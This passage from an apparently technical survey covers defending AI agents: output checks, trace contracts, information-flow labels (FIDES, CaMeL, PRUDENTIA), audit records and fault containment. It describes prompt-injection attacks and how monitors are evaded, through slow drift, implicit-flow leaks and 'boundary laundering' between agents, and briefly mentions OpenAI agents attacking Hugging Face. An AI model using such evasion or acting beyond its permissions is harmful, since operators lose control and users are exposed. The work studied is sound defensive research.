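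Larger models also return wrong values in the correct format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts from texts and transcripts into a given schema. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 46.9% of its answers were correct in every field. The scoring was strict and counted "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American", so some of the errors would do no harm. But a schema check can't distinguish those from harmful errors.

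*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each field its own rule. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and a company may appear as "ABC Corp" or "ABC Corporation". A language model judges free text, so that check is not deterministic. The benchmark also compares outputs with human answers, and annotators spent about eight hours on each company's financial filing. A payment system has no human answers to compare with when an invoice arrives, so its designer has to find some other record that the correct answer must agree with.

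### Contracts on steps and on whole runs

An agent's steps can also each be valid and still add up to a bad run. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes recording every run as a *message-action trace*. Each entry holds the action, the agent that took it, the result, and links to the evidence it relied on. Programs then check the trace against *contracts*, conditions that are either true or false of the record. A *step contract* applies to one entry, and a *trace contract* applies to the run so far or the finished run.

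Their example is a helpdesk assistant that answers customers' emails. A step contract might forbid sending a message to anyone on the opt-out list. A trace contract might require a verification within the last h steps before any action that changes something outside the system. Suppose h is 2 and the assistant does the following:

1. It reads the customer's email.
2. It looks up the customer's history.
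3. It verifies the customer's identity.
4. It asks the delivery company where the parcel is.
5. It drafts a reply.
6. It sends the reply.

Step 6 breaks the trace contract because the last verification was three steps earlier. The run would pass with h set to 3. The trace records the violated contract, its severity and any response, such as blocking the action. An engineer can replay the run from the stored random seed and tool results and go straight to step 6.

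Another contract detects runs that make no progress. The harness adds up the unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and this total must fall at least once in every window of w steps unless the run ends. Two agents that keep passing a ticket back and forth would violate the contract.

An error can occur before the first step that violates a contract. If the assistant misread the delivery date at step 4, no contract would fail until a later step conflicted with a rule, and perhaps none ever would. Paduraru and colleagues count contract failures and task failures separately because a run can obey every contract and still give the customer the wrong date. Their framework also allows a language model to judge whether evidence supports a claim, but a contract that depends on such a judge no longer has a fixed verdict. The researchers have not yet reported an empirical study,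 so it is unknown how well the contracts work in practice.

### Checking a maintenance agent against physics

In physical systems, a checker can use physical constraints, which are firmer than business rules. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, built two checks for an agent that schedules machine maintenance. A separate model estimates from sensor readings how many more operating cycles the machine will last. The agent takes that estimate, looks up the relevant manual and orders the work. An attacker could tamper with the sensor readings or plant text in the manual.

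The first check uses the fact that a machine's remaining life doesn't go up, and drops by at most one cycle per cycle of use. Predictions are capped at 125 cycles, so a healthy machine's prediction can stay there for a while. The program keeps the last 30 predictions it accepted. A prediction of fᵢ cycles made jᵢ cycles ago implies that fᵢ − jᵢ cycles are left now. The program takes the median of these values, with an adjustment for predictions near the cap, and sends the case to a person if the new prediction differs from the median by more than a set tolerance. For example, it would do so if earlier predictions implied 70 cycles and the new one was 5.

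To set the tolerance, they ran the monitor on complete records of machines that nobody had attacked, aiming to flag at most 5% of a machine's readings on average. Using complete records mattered because a rejected prediction doesn't join the history, so one false alarm can lead to a string of them. A version with a five-prediction history, calibrated on single readings instead, flagged 14% of the clean readings.

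The second check compares the agent's decision with a fixed rule. The rule puts an interval of about 28 cycles either side of the machine's predicted remaining life. If the whole interval is below 25 cycles, the machine needs maintenance now. If the whole interval is above 60, it needs nothing. Anything else requires an inspection. In the paper's example, a planted service bulletin urges immediate replacement of a machine with a predicted life of 70 cycles. The agent reports the 70 correctly but orders maintenance now. The decision fails the check because the interval, 42.1 to 97.9 cycles, requires an inspection. A check on the reported number alone would have missed the error, since 70 is inside the interval. The agent then gets one more try before the case goes to a person.

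On 10,196 sets of readings from 100 simulated engines, the history check did much better than a fixed range of allowed values. With the fixed range, an attacker with one chance to tamper unnoticed could trigger needless maintenance in 52.9% of cases where the engine was healthy. The history check cut this to 4.6%. The attacker could hide the failure in 15.1% of failing engines' readings with the fixed range, and in none with the history check. The history check also flagged 2.7% of clean readings.

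They then tested both checks with the language model Qwen3-14B making the decisions. Planted text changed the urgency of the work in 29% of cases when the model had only a defensive prompt, and in none with both checks. They point out that the zero follows from the design, because they define a successful attack as a decision that differs from the rule, and the program rejects every such decision. For tampered sensors, where the design does not guarantee the result, the attack success rate fell from 54% to 12%.

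A check that takes its reference from corrupted data can enforce the decision an attacker wants. With the decision check alone, sensor attacks succeeded 88% of the time, more often than with no check. Under the checker's rule, the false readings required immediate maintenance. The model had often ordered an inspection instead, which happened to be safe, but the checker rejected that answer and steered the model to the wrong one.

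Three other weaknesses remained:

- **Unchecked fields.** Text that changed a part number or a technician's certification succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 18% without the checks.
- **Slow drift.** An attacker who shifted the prediction a little at a time, always within the tolerance, could cause needless maintenance in 63.8% of healthy cases, because each accepted prediction became part of the history.
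- **Forced alarms.** An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working could send 96.1% of cases to a person.

A fixed rule can work out the urgency of a job by itself, so the agent hardly needs a language model for that field. The model is useful for reading manuals, choosing parts and writing the work order, but the rule can't check that work. The team tested its own design, and on the one dataset from a real machine it had only two failures to work with, too few for its false-alarm guarantee to apply.

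### What the Nidus checks missed

It is hard to tell what a set of checks misses when they all pass. Nidus keeps a software project's requirements, components, design and rules in one structured document, and checks every proposed change against the rules before saving it. To find out what these checks miss, Gorinevski attempted 49 deletions on a test copy, each removing one element. The checks rejected 32.

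| Element deleted | Attempts | Rejected by the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Links from requirements to the design | 11 | 11 |
| Components | 6 | 6 |
| Design elements | 6 | 6 |
| Requirements | 11 | 9 |
| Connectors between components | 5 | 0 |
| The rules themselves | 10 | 0 |

A sensible rule can still miss some errors. In the paper's example project, one rule requires every connector to join components that exist. Deleting a component breaks this rule because some connector now leads nowhere. Deleting a connector does not break it, because the rule checks only the connectors that remain. A rule added after the test requires the connectors themselves to exist.

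The ten rule deletions got through because the test copy lacked a setting that makes rules permanent. The real project has this setting, so Gorinevski treats the result as a flaw in the test. The result still shows why the setting matters, because an agent that can delete a rule can make any later change pass. He doesn't explain why two requirements were missed. The check that caught the other nine looks at the list of requirements attached to each feature, so perhaps no feature listed those two.

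Catching 32 of 49 was useful because it exposed specific gaps, but the percentage doesn't apply to other systems. Gorinevski built the system, ran the test himself and has applied for a patent on part of the design. The test also covers only missing elements, so a requirement that is present and linked to the design but wrong would pass.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. Making it stricter usually reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Suppose the supplier adds €30 for delivery to the €1,250 order. A rule that requires an exact match would reject the correct payment of €1,280. A checker with a 10% tolerance would accept it and still reject an incorrect payment of €1,520, while one with a 25% tolerance would accept both.

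When most outputs are right, a checker can stop more right outputs than wrong ones, even if it rarely stops a right one. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices and gets 10 wrong, and the checker stops 90% of the wrong payments and 5% of the right ones. It will stop nine wrong payments and about 50 right ones. This reduces the number of wrong payments that get through from ten to one, but about five in six of the stopped payments are fine, so a clerk who reviews them may start approving them without looking.

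Arunkumar and colleagues estimated the cost of this tradeoff, assuming that each human review costs $45. For a version of their monitor with a history of five predictions, raising the false-alarm target from 5% to 20% of readings increased the average review cost per decision from $1.33 to $7.44. The persistent attacker's success rate fell only from 86.8% to 77.5%. They conclude that no tolerance setting would stop this attacker, who can shape the history that the monitor compares against.

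Better specifications can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the purchase order lists the delivery charge, the checker can require an exact match and still accept €1,280. But somebody has to write that line, and the checker will use it even if it is wrong. The purchase order must also be created independently of the invoice. If the agent created the order by copying the total from the same bad scan, both records will show €1,520 and the payment will pass.

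## Can tracking where data came from keep an agent safe?

The wrong payment passes because the checker compares two figures but has no record that both came from the same scan. Provenance, the record of where data came from, has two uses. In information-flow control, the harness labels data by source or secrecy and restricts where it may go, which can stop an action before it happens. In an audit, investigators use the record afterwards to find out what the agent did and who authorised it.

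### Labels and the rule for combining them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) attaches two labels to each piece of data an agent handles. An *integrity label* marks data as trusted (T), or as untrusted (U) if an outsider could have tampered with it. A *confidentiality label* marks data as public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high).

Anything derived from several inputs takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. If z is derived from x and y, then

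ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ is the label and ⊔, called the join, gives the most restrictive combination. So T ⊔ U = U, and L ⊔ H = H. A summary of nine trusted reports and one untrusted web page is untrusted.

Labels can also list the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text that draws on both. To track integrity, a label can list everyone who might have written part of the data, and combined data gets the names from all its sources. If the agent copied a purchase order from a supplier's scan, the order's label would list the supplier as a possible writer, and a checker could refuse to count the order as independent evidence.

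Suppose a user asks the bill-paying agent to check the inbox and pay whatever is due:

1. The context holds only the developer's instructions and the user's request. Its label is (T, L), trusted and public.
2. The agent fetches an email from a supplier. Outsiders can write to the inbox and its contents are private, so the harness labels the email (U, H).
3. The harness adds the email to the context, whose label becomes (T, L) ⊔ (U, H) = (U, H).
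4. The model proposes to pay €1,250 to the account in the email. The call takes the label (U, H) too, because the email may have influenced it.
5. The policy allows payments only from a trusted context, so the monitor refuses.

The monitor doesn't have to judge whether the email is fraudulent, but it would refuse this payment even if the email were genuine. It would also refuse a payment that the user had fully specified if the model proposed it after reading the email.

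### Why labels spread

In a conventional program, a calculation that uses two variables leaves the label of a third unchanged. In a language model, any token in the context may affect any token the model writes later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the combined labels of all the inputs. After a few tool calls, nearly everything the agent produces is labeled both untrusted and secret, so the labels no longer help to tell a safe action from a dangerous one. The paper calls this *label explosion*.

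Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to test a basic agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they added label tracking and policy checks but no remedy for label spread, the share of Slack tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

One possible remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much an output reveals about each input, removing an input to see whether the agent's actions change, or tracing each input's influence inside the model. All three are open research problems. They would also replace a safe assumption with an estimate, and an attacker could look for text whose influence the estimate misses.

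The designer also has to decide how finely to label the context, since the tokens don't show where one source's text ends and another's begins. The paper suggests labeling each message separately or, for an agent that browses the web, labeling each passage by the site it came from.

### Hiding untrusted data from the planner

The more developed remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the context. The harness stores a tool's result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. In an example from Costa et al., a user asks an agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack. The model calls the email tool, and the harness stores the result as `#read_emails_0`. The model then calls the messaging tool with that name as the message, and the harness replaces the name with the text of the emails. The model never reads the emails, so an instruction planted in them can't change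 the recipient or add another tool call.

If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models. The *planner* chooses the tool calls but never reads untrusted data, while a *quarantined model* reads the data but can't call tools. Planted text can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, but it can't make the agent send it to a stranger.

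Some requests are harder because the next step depends on the content of the data. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. The planner can query the quarantined model and use constrained decoding to limit the answer to yes or no. An attacker can flip the answer but can't put an instruction in it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The attacker may still choose these details.

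### FIDES and its policy checks

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these ideas into a planner called FIDES. It hides a result in a variable only if the result's label is more restrictive than the context's. The planner can therefore read trusted fields, such as a bank transaction's date and amount, while the untrusted description stays hidden. If the planner opens the variable, the context becomes untrusted.

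The harness checks proposed calls against two rules, alone or in combination depending on the tool:

- **Consequential actions.** A call with real consequences may run only if trusted data led to it. The rule can be looser for some arguments. For example, the recipient of a message might have to come from a trusted context, while the text could come from a web search.
- **Confidentiality.** A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who would receive the data is already allowed to read it.

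The confidentiality rule alone doesn't stop an injection, but it limits what data the injection can leak. The rule on consequential actions alone lets an agent send secret data out when the decision to send it came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it.

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo with an attack that names the agent's tools. They counted 152 successful attacks against the basic agent without checks and none against FIDES with them. With the checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could open a variable and then keep acting as before.

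The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the team labelled data and counted successes. AgentDojo's own programs recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers reviewed such cases by hand and discounted them because the benchmark counted some calls that the monitor had blocked, the policy allowed some of the actions, and some attacks only altered text. A user who receives a falsified summary might still call that a successful attack. The team also labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. In effect, the labels came from a complete list of where attacks would appear, which nobody has for a real inbox.

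The checks reduced the number of tasks completed even without an attack. These are the GPT-4o results:

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in every area except travel, where the policy lets many tools run in an untrusted context. There the checks barely affected the basic agent, while GPT-4o's poor handling of variables limited FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from about 8 percentage points to 16. Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

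Even a better model can't complete every task under the policy, because some tasks conflict with it. The next step depends on untrusted data in more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5% of workspace tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the monitor blocks the payment, as the designers intended.

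Hiding data can also lead to bad decisions that break no rule. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts but not the descriptions. It guessed that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. The benchmark counted this as a success.

### Endorsement and declassification

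Designers can also allow exceptions to the labels. *Endorsement* lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, and *declassification* lets it release selected secret data. Someone or something must authorise each exception, and if an attacker can trigger one, the label no longer provides protection.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes endorsement part of planning. Its agent, PRUDENTIA, is built on FIDES, and the two teams share members. The FIDES planner has no access to the policy, so it can open a variable needlessly and then have its next call blocked by the monitor. PRUDENTIA's planner has access to the policy for each tool and the label of its own context. Before opening a variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It then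 either accepts an untrusted context or asks the user to endorse the data.

Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call. Without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls. Endorsement lets the user approve the email once instead. The harness then relabels the email as trusted, and the agent works through the list without further approval.

This saves nine interruptions, but more depends on the one that remains. If an attacker has slipped an eleventh item into the email, a user who skims it will authorise that too. Approving each call separately would give the user a chance to spot the extra action, though Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many prompts start approving them without thinking.

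Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control. Those studies compared how many tasks a defended agent completed without human help with how many an undefended agent completed when it could take any action unchecked. But many products ask the user to approve consequential actions, so the researchers counted how many approvals each agent would need on the tasks it completed, and how many tasks it could finish with none.

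With OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks with no human help, while FIDES completed 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole set of tasks, and FIDES needed 36.8. When approvals were unlimited, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%).

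Needing fewer approvals is useful for a company that would otherwise have staff approve every action. For someone who already lets an agent run without approvals, the checks still mean that it completes fewer tasks. The approval counts come from runs without attacks, on the assumption that people approve every call the task needs. The claim that no attack succeeds depends on people rejecting every malicious call.

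On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that browse simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. But users asked the agent only to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading any untrusted text.

PRUDENTIA doesn't offer declassification, which would lift the restriction on the data altogether. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether a secret should be released depends heavily on the situation, so they would rather ask for approval of each call. They also say information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, since a model can still misread a trusted document.

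### CaMeL in later tests

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the environment, and writes a complete Python program for the task. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add new branches.

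Later papers report that CaMeL provides strong security but completes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 user tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, though the adaptation may have hurt CaMeL's performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

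Planning everything in advance is harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan must cover whatever might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

### Where labels get lost

A guarantee based on labels holds only where the harness keeps track of them. Garby and colleagues show how CaMeL can lose one inside a single program. Suppose a planted instruction tries to reveal whether a customer's balance exceeds a threshold. If the program sends an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email, because the decision to send it depends on a secret. But a program can hide that dependence with two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, which both start as true:

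1. If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is still true, set `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is still true, send the email.

When the balance is high, step 1 makes `tmp` false and secret. The program therefore skips the assignment in step 2, so `rich` stays true and CaMeL leaves its label public. Step 3 then sends the email. When the balance is low, no email goes out, so the attacker learns the answer either way. Computer scientists have known about this leak since the 1970s. It occurs because a monitor that follows only the branch a program takes can't label an assignment on the branch the program skips.

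FIDES has a similar gap by design. It enforces *explicit secrecy*, which covers the direct movement of data but not what an outsider can infer from the order of the tool calls. A stronger property, *noninterference*, would ensure that secrets have no effect on anything an outsider can see. Costa and colleagues decided against it because it would bar an agent that had read a secret from nearly every publicly visible action.

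Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no additional policies on its tool calls. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their original plans. The coordinating agent then sent the notification agent the request "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary. The notification agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, so its planner added a step to email the outside address.

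They call this failure *boundary laundering*. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On a benchmark they adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering was rare on the benchmark, but it showed that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

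Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation updates it. Endorsement is an explicit command that a reviewer can find in the code. They used Lean to prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. This form still allows a program to leak information by failing to finish. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. The theorem limits how labelled data can influence results, so it doesn't guarantee that every attack in a benchmark will fail.

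### A record that ties each action to its permission

All of these designs use provenance to decide what may happen next. Auditors also need it afterwards, in a form that nobody can change undetected. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) describe such a record, which they built at their company, AlphaBitCore. Its *contract* states whose authority the agent acts under, what it may do and for how long. Its *event record* lists what happened. Its *replay context* stores what an auditor needs to run the task again, such as software versions, random seeds and the responses that tools returned.

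An action enters the record as follows:

1. The planner proposes the action.
2. A gateway checks it against the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
3. If the gateway allows it, a component called the effector prepares to carry it out. Only the effector has the credentials to change anything.
4. Before acting, the effector sends an entry to a recorder, which signs it. The entry points to the gateway's decision and contains a *hash* of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry does.
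5. The effector carries out the action.

If someone later edits, deletes or reorders an entry, the hashes no longer match. In the paper's example, an agent looks up two weeks of prices for a share, and an attacker later changes the prices in the stored response. The record then fails the check because the response doesn't match its hash. If the agent had also tried to place an order with a broker, the gateway would have recorded a denial, and the record would also be invalid if it showed a trade following from that denial.

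To replay the run, an auditor feeds the stored responses back to the software instead of contacting the live services. In a *deterministic replay*, this produces the same result and the same changes as the original run. The software must always give the same output for the same input, which may be hard to arrange for a language model that another company hosts. Deterministic replay also fails if the software used an undeclared input, which an auditor can't detect from the event record alone.

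Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one machine. In 10,000 trials of each type, it rejected every record they had tampered with and every action that had bypassed the gateway, and accepted every clean record. They point out that these results follow from the design, because the attacks didn't include stealing a signing key. Someone with the recorder's key could write a false history, and someone with the effector's credentials could act without leaving a record. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, much less than a language model usually takes to answer.

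A valid record shows that the contract allowed the action, which may still have been harmful.

### When the record comes too late

Agents often take actions that nobody can undo. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that provenance available only after the harm can't support interception or recovery. They are right about interception, since an auditor who finds a fraudulent payment after it has gone through can't stop it. The claim about recovery seems too strong, because the bank still needs to know which account received the money before it can try to get it back.

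Hu and colleagues also want the record to show who was responsible. They define a party's contribution to a harm as

κ = Pr(harm | the run) − Pr(harm | the run without that party's decisions).

Nobody can observe the second probability directly, so an investigator would have to estimate it, for example by replaying the run with one component removed. Replaying requires a sufficiently complete record of the run.

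To make provenance useful earlier, they trained monitors that read an agent's actions as they happen and estimate whether the run will fail. On four benchmarks, the monitors did better than both chance and a language model asked to judge without training for the task. One version sorts the agent's behaviour into named states that a person can inspect. For example, when a web agent left its assigned site for an outside search engine, on average about 40% of the way through a run, the monitor estimated the risk of failure at 0.434. If that estimate is right, stopping every such run would interrupt more successes than failures. The monitors also predict failure on benchmark tasks rather than harm, so an agent that completes its task but leaks a password on the way would count as a success.

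### Origin and truth

A digital signature can show that an invoice came from a particular supplier and that nobody changed it on the way. This is stronger evidence than the name in an email's "from" field, so a designer may want to use it to relax a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests relaxing labels for signed documentation or for code changes from an authenticated maintainer, but only where a policy explicitly allows it. The paper warns that authentication establishes only where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct.

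Labels have the same limit, because "trusted" describes the source and not the content. FIDES assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can change a tool description. A trusted source can also be wrong without any attack. If an honest supplier signs an invoice with the wrong amount, the payment can satisfy every rule about where the data came from and still need checking against the purchase order.

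## How can a failure be kept from spreading?

A wrong payment can go out even when it satisfies every rule, check and label. Fault containment limits the damage that follows. The designer assumes that one agent has already made a serious mistake or come under an attacker's control, then works out what else it can reach, how much it can spend and how long it can keep acting.

### What each boundary limits

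| Boundary | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | The memory and files that the agent's code can reach | Flaws in the operating system that all processes share |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate operating system for each agent | Flaws in the software that runs the virtual machines |
| Network egress rules | The outside addresses that the agent can contact | Data sent to a permitted address |
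| Narrow, short-lived credentials | What other systems let the agent do, and for how long | Harmful use of the permissions it does have |
| Separate data stores | The records that the agent can read or corrupt | False records that it passes on to other agents |
| Spending and call budgets | The total cost or number of actions | Harm from a few cheap actions |
| Circuit breakers | How long a run of failures continues | A harmful action that succeeds the first time |

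A process is a running program, and the operating system keeps each process out of the others' memory. A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent its own copy of the operating system. An agent that takes over this copy still has to get through another layer of software to reach the rest of the computer. But even a perfectly isolated agent can delete the customer database if it holds the administrator's password and the network rules let it connect.

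Circuit breakers come from the design of large online services, where programs that keep retrying a failing service can bring it down completely. The breaker counts recent failures and refuses further calls after, say, five in a minute. After a pause, it lets one trial call through and resumes normal service only if that call succeeds. For an agent, the trigger might also be the same call repeated ten times, or a long series of steps that changes nothing.

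OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened several of these boundaries after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when not in use. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The document gives no test results for these controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxing as one of several protections, alongside model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

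Other companies can now buy or download parts of this. IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?* reports that in September Nvidia announced OpenShell, an open-source runtime that blocks agents from unauthorised systems and data. The head of a privacy start-up told the outlet that such tools were needed but would take a lot of work to integrate. Much of that work is deciding which permissions each agent needs.

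### One compromised agent, with shared and separate credentials

Suppose a company runs four agents. One sorts incoming invoices, one pays them, one answers customers and one plans staff shifts. The sorting agent reads mail from strangers all day, so it is the likeliest to come under an attacker's control. How far the attacker gets depends on the credential that the agent presents to other systems:

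| | All four agents share one credential | Each agent has its own |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice inbox | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a supplier | Yes | No |
| Read customer records | All 40,000 | None |
| Change staff shifts | Yes | No |
| How long a stolen copy works | Until somebody replaces it | At most 15 minutes |
| Agents that stop when the company revokes it | Four | One |

The last row affects how quickly people act, because an engineer who has to shut down four services to stop one suspicious agent will probably want to be sure first, which gives the attacker more time.

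The 15-minute limit helps only against a stolen copy of a credential. An attacker who controls the agent can keep requesting new credentials through it until somebody blocks the renewals.

Separate credentials also don't stop the sorting agent from causing payments indirectly. It can put a false invoice in the paying agent's queue, and the paying agent then uses its own valid credential to send the money. Security researchers call a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a *confused deputy*. Invoices must still be compared with purchase orders, which the sorting agent must not be able to edit.

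A daily budget limits the loss if the attacker takes over the paying agent. A narrow credential doesn't help much in that case, because paying is that agent's job. At one payment a minute and a limit of €5,000 per payment, the agent could send €75,000 in 15 minutes. A daily budget of €10,000 would stop it after two of these payments, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. The budget would also block legitimate payments on a busy day, so someone has to be able to raise it, and that person's credential needs protecting too.

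### Why backups fail together

Designers often add a second or third component in case the first fails. As Wing warned, this helps much less when the components don't fail independently.

Suppose three copies of a model check each payment, and each copy misses 10% of the wrong ones. If the misses were independent, all three copies would miss 0.1% of the wrong payments (0.1³). But if one miss in ten has a cause that affects all three copies, such as a blurred digit, these shared causes alone make all three miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Separate causes add about 0.07% (0.09³), for a total of about 1.07%, more than ten times the rate for independent misses. Reliability engineers call multiple failures from a shared cause *common-cause failure*.

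People who work separately can also write programs that fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, then ran them all on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on more than 1,200 of those inputs, far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently. The individual programs were very reliable, but some inputs were hard for several programmers to handle correctly.

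Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across providers. So buying the second-best model from another company may add less protection than it seems to, and better models may not fix this.

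This study measured ordinary mistakes on test questions and in screening job applications. Deliberate attacks may produce even more shared errors, because copies with the same weights differ only in the random sampling of their words. A second model therefore gives weaker evidence than a different kind of check, such as a fixed program that compares the output with an independently created record.

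Agents that run on different models can still fail together if they share a memory, a credential service or a search index. One false entry in a shared memory reaches every agent that reads it. Giving each agent its own memory prevents this, but then the agents can't learn from one another's work. As a compromise, all agents can read the shared memory, but new entries are added only after a check.

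### How errors move between agents

A fault can also spread through the messages agents send one another, without a shared store. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia with 30 experts. It recommends analysing, before deployment, how one agent's failure, manipulation or misconfiguration could trigger failures in the agents that depend on it. It also warns that there may be too many interacting components for a human analyst to follow. Both points are expert opinions rather than measured results.

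How far a failure spreads depends partly on how many other agents each agent writes to. If, for example, planted text compromises a quarter of the agents that read it, a compromised agent that writes to two others compromises 0.5 more on average, and the spread usually dies out. If each writes to six others, the average is 1.5, and the number of newly compromised agents grows by half each round until few are left to reach. Even if the designer can't make the model more resistant, they can remove connections or restrict what passes along them.

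In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how a multi-agent system's structure affects its resilience to faulty agents. They introduced mistakes into agents' messages in six systems and compared their performance on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent directs others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures tested. Adding an agent to review and correct messages fixed up to 96.4% of the errors.

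The hierarchy did well against faults of this kind, but its directing agent is an obvious target for an attacker, because a compromised director's instructions reach every agent below it. An attacker may also mislead the reviewing agent. The multi-CaMeL design keeps data out of the channel that carries instructions, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing an attack.

### Bounded Autonomy: a budget the agent cannot renew

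Some attackers aim only to increase the operator's costs. Text planted in a tool's result stays in the context, so the model processes it again on every later call. If the text is 30,000 tokens long and the agent makes ten more calls, the model processes an extra 300,000 tokens. The agent may still finish the task correctly, and the operator may not notice the attack until the bill arrives. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which such attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times.

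A simple limit on each attempt doesn't solve the problem if the agent gets a fresh allowance whenever it retries. Their design therefore ties the budget to the work:

1. Trusted software called the Host divides the task into fixed steps, each with its permitted tools and a test for completion. The agent can plan freely within a step but can't add steps.
2. The Host opens a step only after checking in the business's own records that the earlier steps it depends on are complete. A tool result that merely states "completed" has no effect.
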